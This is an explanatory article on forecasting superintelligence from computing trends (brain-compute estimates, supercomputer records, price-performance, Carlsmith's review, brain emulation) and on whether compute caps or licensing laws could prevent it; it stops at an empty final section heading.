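# Forecasting superintelligence from computing trends, and whether a legal ban could prevent it

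## The two questions and the quantities they turn on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to predict when machines might reach that level, often by estimating how much computation a machine would need and when computers could supply it. A separate question is whether a law could stop anyone from building such a machine.

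Both questions depend on compute, the amount of calculation available to an AI system or used by it. Forecasters like compute because they can measure it and because it has grown exponentially for decades. Regulators are interested in it because it requires chips, which are physical objects. AI developers also need skilled people, data and algorithms, but data and algorithms are easily copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties that make chips a good target for regulation: large clusters of them are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, inspectors can count them, and very few firms can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and the most complex machine in the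 process is built only by the Dutch company ASML.

A mistake about how much compute advanced AI needs therefore causes errors in both the forecast and the assessment of a ban. If advanced AI needs little compute, it arrives sooner, and a law that restricts chips is less able to prevent it.

### Superintelligence and human-level AI

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998, first written in 1997) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with social skills and wisdom counted as well as creative work in science. It could be, for example, one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, with or without conscious experiences. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation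 with the scientific community, for instance. It also excludes chess programs, however well they play, because they are good at only one field.

Human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Most compute estimates in this literature are for human-level AI, because the human brain provides something to measure. Extending them to superintelligence takes a further argument. Bostrom also describes an in-between case, "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a human one. Bills that would ban superintelligence have their own definitions, so it helps to check which of these a forecast or legal text refers to.

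### Units of calculation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.2. A person who did one every second, without sleeping, would do about 32 million in a year. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed (older texts write "ops"). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, based on the price and performance figures in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. The person would need about 32 million years to match one second of the chip's work. A chip of this class costs as much as a new car and draws around 1,000 watts, about the same as a countertop microwave.

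FLOP/s and FLOP are easy to confuse. Estimates of the brain's processing power are in FLOP/s, while legal thresholds for AI models are usually in FLOP, so comparing them requires specifying a length of time. A machine that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for thirty years would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

Training is the process that produces an AI model: a program works through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. One H100 at its theoretical peak would need about 16,000 years for that, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. (Real training runs fall well short of the peak.)

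Running one copy of the finished model, called inference, takes much less compute than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may go into training a leading model with the few that can run it afterwards. He adds that the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues still judge that most of the world's AI compute goes to running models, because so many people use them. For a law, the important number is the compute needed to run a single copy.

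### What grows, and how fast

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip. The Computer History Museum's page *1965* describes how Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points and extended it to 1975. The line doubled every 12 months and reached 65,000 components. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and by 1997 Bostrom was citing eighteen months and applying the law to processor speed. Over ten years, a doubling every two years multiplies the starting figure by 32, a doubling every eighteen months by about 100, and a doubling every year by about 1,000.

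Component counts do not directly show what a research laboratory can afford. Bostrom therefore proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, a quantity now known as price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in FLOP/s per dollar, at 32-bit precision and in 2024 prices. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so two price-performance series that use different precisions can disagree without either being wrong. Epoch AI's series corrects for this by multiplying speed by the number of bits. Epoch AI calculates that an average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or nearly 90 billion 16-bit operations per second. Computation can become cheaper even as chips become more expensive. The H100 cost six times as much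 as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, but Epoch AI calculates that it did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a training job that occupies 900 chips for a month today will occupy 100 chips for a month in two years. The name is a little misleading because better training data also contributes, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead. The rate is very uncertain. The same essay gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60×.

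Growth in effective compute is the physical gain multiplied by the algorithmic gain. A developer with twice as many chips and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. This calculation assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large training runs, which may be false. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

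### The forecasting formula

Suppose a developer can use an amount of compute C today, and this amount grows by a factor g every year. After T years the developer has C × gᵀ. If advanced AI requires an amount R, it becomes affordable when C × gᵀ = R. Taking logarithms and solving for T gives the formula behind nearly every forecast from computing trends:

**years to arrival = log(compute required ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

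In an invented example, the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, the largest affordable training run is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the affordable amount quadruples every year. The requirement is 10,000 times the largest affordable run. The wait is the logarithm of 10,000, which is 4, divided by the logarithm of 4, which is about 0.602, or about 6.6 years. The table shows how errors in the inputs change this result.

| Compute required | Wait if compute grows 4× a year | Wait if compute grows 2× a year |
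|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (1,000 times less) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP (the original guess) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 10³³ FLOP (1,000 times more) | 11.6 years | 23.3 years |

When growth is 4× a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement moves the date by only five years, while halving the growth factor delays it by 6.6 years. A wrong requirement adds or subtracts a fixed number of years, log(error) ÷ log(g), however far off the date is. A wrong growth factor lengthens or shortens the entire wait, and if the true factor is 1, the wait never ends. Distant forecasts are therefore much more exposed to mistakes about growth than near ones.

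Bostrom relied on the first of these properties. His 1997 calculation put human-equivalent hardware between 2004 and 2024, and he remarked in a footnote that a tenfold increase in his upper estimate of the brain's processing power would add only three to five years. This matches the formula, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years at one doubling a year and 5 years at one every eighteen months.

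Choosing g takes judgement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. A 1,000-fold gap would take 4.3 years to close at the first rate and 17 at the second. Most of the difference comes from higher spending, since the cost of training has been rising 3.5× a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5. Extending the 5× trend for a decade therefore assumes, among other things, that training budgets keep growing 3.5× a year.

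In the formula, a forecaster can treat algorithmic progress as either reducing the compute required or speeding up growth in effective compute, but doing both counts it twice. In the invented example, algorithmic progress of 3× a year would raise the annual growth factor from 4 to 12 and cut the wait from 6.6 years to 3.7.

The formula gives the date at which whoever C describes can afford enough compute. Bostrom allowed up to a decade between the world's best supercomputer reaching the required speed and AI researchers getting access to a similar machine. The formula also assumes that someone will know how to use the hardware, which may be its weakest assumption.

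### Prohibition, moratorium, cap and licence

Bostrom also wrote in his paper that political opposition might grow once machines approached human level, but he suspected that profit, curiosity, ideology and the desire for power could keep people from agreeing on a collective ban or carrying it out. People who discuss such a ban often have quite different laws in mind.

A prohibition is a law that forbids building a class of AI system, either indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary. In practice, when a moratorium expires, its supporters must win the argument again to keep it, whereas under a prohibition those who want to resume building must make the case for doing so.

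A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute, or the number of chips, that anyone may use. A prohibition on superintelligence may well need such a cap to be enforceable, because the cap restricts an input, whereas no inspector can observe the prohibited outcome until it is too late to prevent. Barnett's paper describes a scheme of this kind, in which states would forbid training above a set number of FLOP, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips, while existing models stayed in use. He argues that slowing or steering AI development would require much the same measures as halting it.

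Compute caps become less effective as algorithms improve, and the forecasting formula gives a rough idea of how quickly. Suppose a dangerous system needs 1,000 times more training compute than the cap allows. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the system could be trained within the cap after 6.3 years. At 60× a year, it would take 1.7 years. Barnett's scheme therefore includes limits on research that would make training more efficient, although regulating research is far more intrusive than regulating chips.

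A licensing rule allows an activity under certain conditions. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, gives the example of a regulator that requires developers to register and get a licence for any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps after a risk assessment. If the regulator never grants a licence, the rule works as a cap. A reporting threshold is weaker still, because it only requires developers to notify the government. The United States had one at 10²⁶ operations under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked.

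### The kinds of evidence

Hardware trends supply the growth factor in the formula and show how steady it has been, but they don't measure how much computing is required. To estimate that, some forecasters use measurements of the brain, which indicate how much processing occurs in the one system known to have human-level intelligence. These measurements are also relevant to brain emulation, the proposal to scan a brain and run a model of its cells and connections that behaves as the original does. Models based on training compute estimate how much computing it would take to produce a capable system with today's methods, and their results can be given as probabilities spread over years.

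Tests of current systems show whether ability has risen along with compute. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Surveys record what experts and practised forecasters expect and how often they change their minds, so they are better evidence about opinion than about AI.

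On the legal side, the texts of bills and treaties show what a ban would forbid and whom it would bind. Enforcement studies examine verification, the means by which parties check that others keep to a limit, and can identify ways a party might cheat without being caught. The history of restrictions on other technologies shows which ones lasted and under what conditions, though no earlier case matches AI closely. Researchers use formal models for both questions, to study research feedback (AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems) and whether rival states would keep an agreement. These models can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but the assumptions need evidence from other sources.

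## Hardware trends and the brain's processing power

The forecasting formula requires an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI needs. In the 1990s forecasters based this estimate on the brain, asking how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work. Discussion still centers on two estimates from that decade, which differ by a factor of a thousand. One comes from counting the signals that pass between nerve cells, and the other from comparing a small piece of nervous tissue with a computer program that does a similar job.

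### Counting the brain's signals

Bostrom reached the higher answer by multiplying four numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, or nerve cells. Each neuron has about 5 × 10³ synapses, the junctions where signals pass from one neuron to another. Each synapse carries about 10² signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits of information:

**10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷**

Bostrom rounded the product to 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting each bit as one operation by convention, though a computer may need more or less than one operation to handle a bit. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant, with large pools of neurons often having to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. A simulation that tracked signals to the nearest millisecond would need about ten times as many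 operations, but he made little allowance for this because he suspected that his other inputs were already too high.

### Scaling up from the retina

The lower estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

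Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's processing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the estimate would be consistent with the two players' similar strength. This is weak support, since nobody had measured what share of the brain a grandmaster uses for chess.

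Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, which he acknowledged is probably too few to simulate a neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, whereas Bostrom's 10¹⁷ allows for simulating every neuron separately. Much of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from a difference in what the computer has to do. Bostrom noted that if engineers can only work out how to replace the groups by first building a whole artificial brain, the more efficient programs will come after human-level AI already exists.

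In one of the comments published with the essay, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also preferred to scale by number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, although this smaller multiplier would imply that it was too large. Moravec replied that volume is the fairer measure because evolution can use two small neurons as easily as one large one. Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on connections between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10¹⁶.

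### Turning the estimates into dates

Bostrom started with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that the record speed would double every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ operations per second requires a 67-fold increase, or about 6.1 doublings. The table applies the same calculation to the higher estimate, both rounded and unrounded.

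| Speed required | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Dates in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | (not given separately) |

For 10¹⁷, a direct calculation gives dates one to two years earlier than those Bostrom published. He may have used the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which reproduces his dates almost exactly. Rounding does not explain the 2008 date for the lower estimate, but a one-year discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties. Bostrom himself had a bigger reservation, which was that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Both dates for the upper estimate fall outside that period.

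Moravec asked when a machine with the brain's speed would cost about $1,000, because he doubted that anyone would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he put the requirement at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In his 1998 essay, he raised the requirement tenfold, but because computers were also improving faster, he still expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

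Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the same kind of forecast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 device to match it by about 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶. Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029 and the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, for 2045. Both dates rest on arguments about software as well as hardware.

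### When supercomputers reached the estimates

The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers published twice a year since 1993, provides a record for checking the dates. It ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The leader in November 1997 was ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories. According to TOP500's *ASCI Red*, it reached 1.34 × 10¹² FLOP/s on Linpack and had a theoretical peak of 1.83 × 10¹², so Bostrom's starting figure was reasonable.

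In November 2003 the fastest computer was Japan's Earth Simulator, which TOP500 (2003) listed at 3.6 × 10¹³, too slow to meet the earliest of Bostrom's dates. The record passed 10¹⁴ in the first half of 2005, when engineers doubled the size of IBM's BlueGene/L. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists it at 1.37 × 10¹⁴. Engineers doubled its size again within six months, and TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) lists it at 2.8 × 10¹⁴, with no other computer above 10¹⁴. The trade magazine eWeek, in *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List*, treated Moravec's estimate as a measurement and reported that the machine was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain.

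Supercomputers took another thirteen years to reach the upper estimate of 10¹⁷. China's Sunway TaihuLight held first place for two years at 9.3 × 10¹⁶, until the American machine Summit became the first to pass 10¹⁷, as ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) reported. Summit's speed in June 2018 was 1.22 × 10¹⁷ (TOP500, 2018). Frontier, another American machine, was the first on the list to pass 10¹⁸, in 2022. A Chinese machine may have done so earlier, because China has several computers of this class that it does not enter, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

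China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and counts five machines at or above 10¹⁸. LineShine kept first place at the same speed in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

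| List | Fastest machine | FLOP/s on Linpack | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.34 × 10¹² | |
| November 2005 | BlueGene/L | 2.81 × 10¹⁴ | 12 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | 17 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 23 months |

Both crossings fell inside Bostrom's ranges, 2005 within 2004–2008 and 2018 within 2015–2024, which is a good result for a forecast made two decades ahead. He was lucky in one respect, since the record kept pace with his faster assumption only until about 2005 and has slowed since. The exact doubling times depend on which lists one compares, because the record moves in jumps. In a 2000 postscript, he thought hardware was running ahead of schedule and cited IBM's plan for a machine capable of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. BlueGene/L reached a little over a quarter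 of that speed in 2005.

However, Linpack overstates how fast these machines run many programs. HPCG, a second benchmark, imitates programs that spend much of their time fetching data from memory. LineShine leads that ranking too, but with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. No ranked computer had reached 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on HPCG by November 2026. But many AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, and on a benchmark that allows it, El Capitan, the second-placed machine, reaches 1.67 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The record speed could therefore be about a hundred times lower or about eight times higher than the Linpack record, depending on the work that a brain-like program would involve.

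The list also no longer shows where most computing is going. Only 27 new machines entered in November 2026, the fewest in its history. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The two largest sites that Epoch AI tracks have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so that is roughly 20,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate.

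### When that speed became cheap

For most purposes, the price of brain-like speed matters more than when a machine first reaches it. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converted Moravec's estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that renting that much computing cost about $3 an hour. At the same prices, Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost $1,000 an hour and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ would have cost $10,000. Grace remarked that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

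Moravec's own target was a $1,000 machine. By 2009 he was less optimistic and wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, because price reductions had slowed. Epoch AI's price data suggest that his original forecast was nearly right about speed. At the end of 2025, each dollar spent on AI chips bought nearly 90 billion 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, almost exactly his requirement. Kurzweil's forecast was much less accurate, since the same $1,000 fell short of his 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 230, five years after his date. Both comparisons favor the forecasts, because they count only the chips and treat a 16-bit operation as equal to the operations Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind.

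Moravec estimated that the brain stores about a byte in each of 10¹⁴ synapses, and he expected computers to keep having about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they had throughout their history. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he treated speed as the bottleneck. AI chips now have far less memory than that for their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a tenth of one chip matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but matching his estimate of its memory would take 1,250 chips. Slower storage is far cheaper, but it can't replace this memory in programs that need their data quickly.

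Computing can also be called cheap when it costs no more than a person's pay. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) assumes a wage of $100 an hour, or about $2.6 million over three years of continuous work, and estimates when that sum would buy computing power equal to a brain's. Using a range of 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, it gave a 30% chance that the date had already passed, 45% that it would come by 2040 and 25% that it would come later. At late-2025 prices, $2.6 million of AI chips provides about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is enough for most of that range, including Bostrom's rounded figure. If these brain estimates are sound, hardware with the brain's raw speed probably already costs no more than a person paid that wage.

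### What AI could do at each date

When BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, AI was nowhere near human level. Bostrom wrote that October that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and he wrote much the same in March 2008. In the 2008 postscript, he also corrected a common misreading of his paper, whose abstract outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the century. He had not meant to deny that there was also a case against, and all things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. That estimate can't be scored yet, and even after 2033 a single outcome would be little evidence of whether it was well judged.

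By 2018, when the supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ operations per second, programs could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people, though they failed on altered images that people recognise easily. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go better than any human by playing about five million games against itself. Each of these systems did one kind of task. In 2022, when Frontier debuted, the language model ChatGPT could write fluent prose and short computer programs on almost any subject, but it made elementary mistakes in reasoning and invented facts.

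AI's abilities therefore improved a lot between the lower estimate and 10¹⁸, but the timing is poor evidence that the upper estimate was right. Over the same years researchers also improved their algorithms, gathered far more data and spent far more on training, and these changes could explain the improvement as well as faster supercomputers could. The hardware record shows that engineers can build machines with the raw speed these estimates call for. It doesn't show when somebody will write the software, as the AI of 2005 illustrates.

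### Carlsmith's review of the brain estimates

By 2020 the fastest machines had passed both classic estimates, so it mattered more whether the estimates were accurate. That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published Joseph Carlsmith's long review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a speed that would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right software. That speed need not be the minimum. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one old bridge exists. The builder can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but fewer might do.

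He used four methods, one of them on two parts of the brain.

| Method | What it starts from | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between brain cells | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | edge and motion detection | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from newer retina models | neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | neural networks that classify images | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
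| Limit | the brain's energy supply | up to about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | traffic between parts of the brain | about 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which is a more careful version of Bostrom's multiplication. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds an amount in the same range, and he judges that learning and other kinds of signalling in the brain probably don't add enough to change the range. The main difference from Bostrom is the firing rate, which Bostrom assumed to be 100 signals a second. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's product falls from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, much closer to Moravec's estimate.

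The functional method is Moravec's approach, and Carlsmith found two problems with the original version. First, the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different light levels. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, though they may use more computation than necessary. Second, Moravec multiplied his retina figure by 100,000 to estimate the whole brain, but the multiplier could be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one scales by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

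For the visual cortex, which processes images, Carlsmith started from a network that classifies a picture with 10⁹ FLOP. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. In his middle case, he multiplied this by 100 because the network falls short of human vision, and assumed that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his guesses for the shortfall and the task's share of the visual cortex "very made-up".

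The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling, because the brain could in theory compute in ways that erase few bits, but several experts told Carlsmith that the true requirement is far lower. He did not examine the communication method in detail. One estimate using that method compares the brain's internal traffic with that of a single Nvidia V100 chip and suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Another scales up from supercomputers and gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

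Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. A single H100 runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He cautioned that neuroscientists do not agree on the question and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. Coefficient Giving still hosts the 2020 text, with a note that some of its content may be outdated.

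His range overlaps the classic estimates and is, if anything, wider, so two decades of neuroscience did not narrow the estimates much. This uncertainty affects the forecast date less than it seems. At the historical doubling times in the supercomputer table, computing power grows by a factor of 10,000 in 13 to 25 years, and most of those years have already passed.

### Did weak hardware cause AI's early failures?

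AI research stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s after failing to deliver on its early promises, and sceptics took this as a reason to doubt later forecasts. Bostrom argued that the failures were due to a lack of computing power, which was about to be overcome. The computers of the 1970s had about the processing power of an insect's nervous system, and the programs of the time reached about an insect's level of intelligence. On this view, nobody could have built human-level AI then, however good their ideas.

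According to Moravec, general computing power grew about a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions per second throughout. As prices fell, AI laboratories bought cheaper computers, moving from machines worth millions of dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and then to $10,000 workstations. After 1990 the power available to each program began doubling every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars soon followed.

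He also estimated the computing speed that different abilities require. A million instructions per second is enough to track a white line on a road, ten million to follow complex grey patches, and a hundred million to follow an ordinary road. Chess was his best example because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity. Chess programs kept improving while the rest of AI stalled, and went from beginner to world champion in about forty years.

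Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, raised two objections in the comments on the essay. One was that if computing power determines how fast AI progresses, dismissing most researchers and giving their computers to the rest should speed it up, which seems absurd. Moravec replied with a small model in which AI arrives once a researcher's computer reaches 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A thousand researchers with ordinary machines reach that speed in year 20. If funders kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on better computers for them, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. This is a reasonable answer, but in giving it Moravec concedes that progress also depends on how many people are looking for ideas.

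Hanson's other, more damaging objection is that progress in chess, vision and speech does not show that hardware was also the constraint in fields where the shortage seemed to be knowledge. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the constraint there. Moravec answered that researchers had underestimated how much unconscious processing ordinary thought requires. He argued that this processing needs both speed and a vast store of knowledge, but offered no evidence from the fields where knowledge seemed to be lacking.

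Włodzisław Duch, a computational scientist in Poland, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second and had produced little. He named Go as a game where structure matters more than in chess. Go later provided evidence for both men's views, because AlphaGo Zero needed both an enormous amount of computing and a method of learning from self-play that nobody had in 1998.

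Later software allows a test of Bostrom's claim that the early efforts could not have succeeded. Suppose a laboratory in 1975 had the complete design of ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015. Carlsmith cites figures of about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and 10¹⁹ to train the network. At a million operations per second, the laboratory's computer would have taken nearly three hours to classify one image and more than 300,000 years to train the network. So for AI that learns from data, better ideas alone would not have been enough, because the hardware was too weak.

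Bostrom's view of learning methods gives the claim some further support. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way to adjust a neural network's weights, works for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scales badly. Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. The method looked like a dead end in 1997, but it turned out to work once researchers had much more computing power and data and had made many improvements in how they applied it.

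The case that sufficient hardware guarantees success is much weaker. Computing at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain cost $3 an hour in 2015, and human-level AI did not follow. Part of the reason is that the classic estimates cover only the computation needed to run a mind, while a developer must first train one. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would take about 160,000 years. A laboratory in 2015 would also have lacked the Transformer design, which researchers did not publish until 2017.

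## Brain emulation as a route without new inventions

Even with enough hardware, a developer has to invent a design for the mind and then train it. Copying a brain would avoid both steps, because evolution has already supplied the design and the brain has already done its learning. The argument that this could lead to human-level AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Human brains produce human-level intelligence.
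2. A brain consists of physical parts that affect one another in regular ways, and a computer can calculate those effects.
3. A good enough scanner could record the parts of one brain and how they connect.
4. A computer running a model built from that scan would therefore have human-level intelligence, even if nobody could explain why.

On this view, human-level AI requires better microscopes and faster computers but no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a detailed plan for emulating a brain after a workshop of specialists in Oxford. In their account, emulation mainly requires knowing how a piece of brain tissue responds to signals, rather than why it has its structure. If thinking depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm, for example, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if the programmers don't know about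 it. Researchers would still need some understanding to decide which features of the tissue to record.

The plan also assumes that below some level of detail, a simple summary of what the small parts do can replace the parts themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program that imitates an old computer can track the machine's bits and ignore the currents in its wires. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies affect large ones, so a model that omits the small eddies gives wrong results. Nobody has shown at what level, if any, the brain has scale separation, and without it emulation is infeasible.

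A brain emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as the behaviour they produce. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

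### Copying the brain's principles instead

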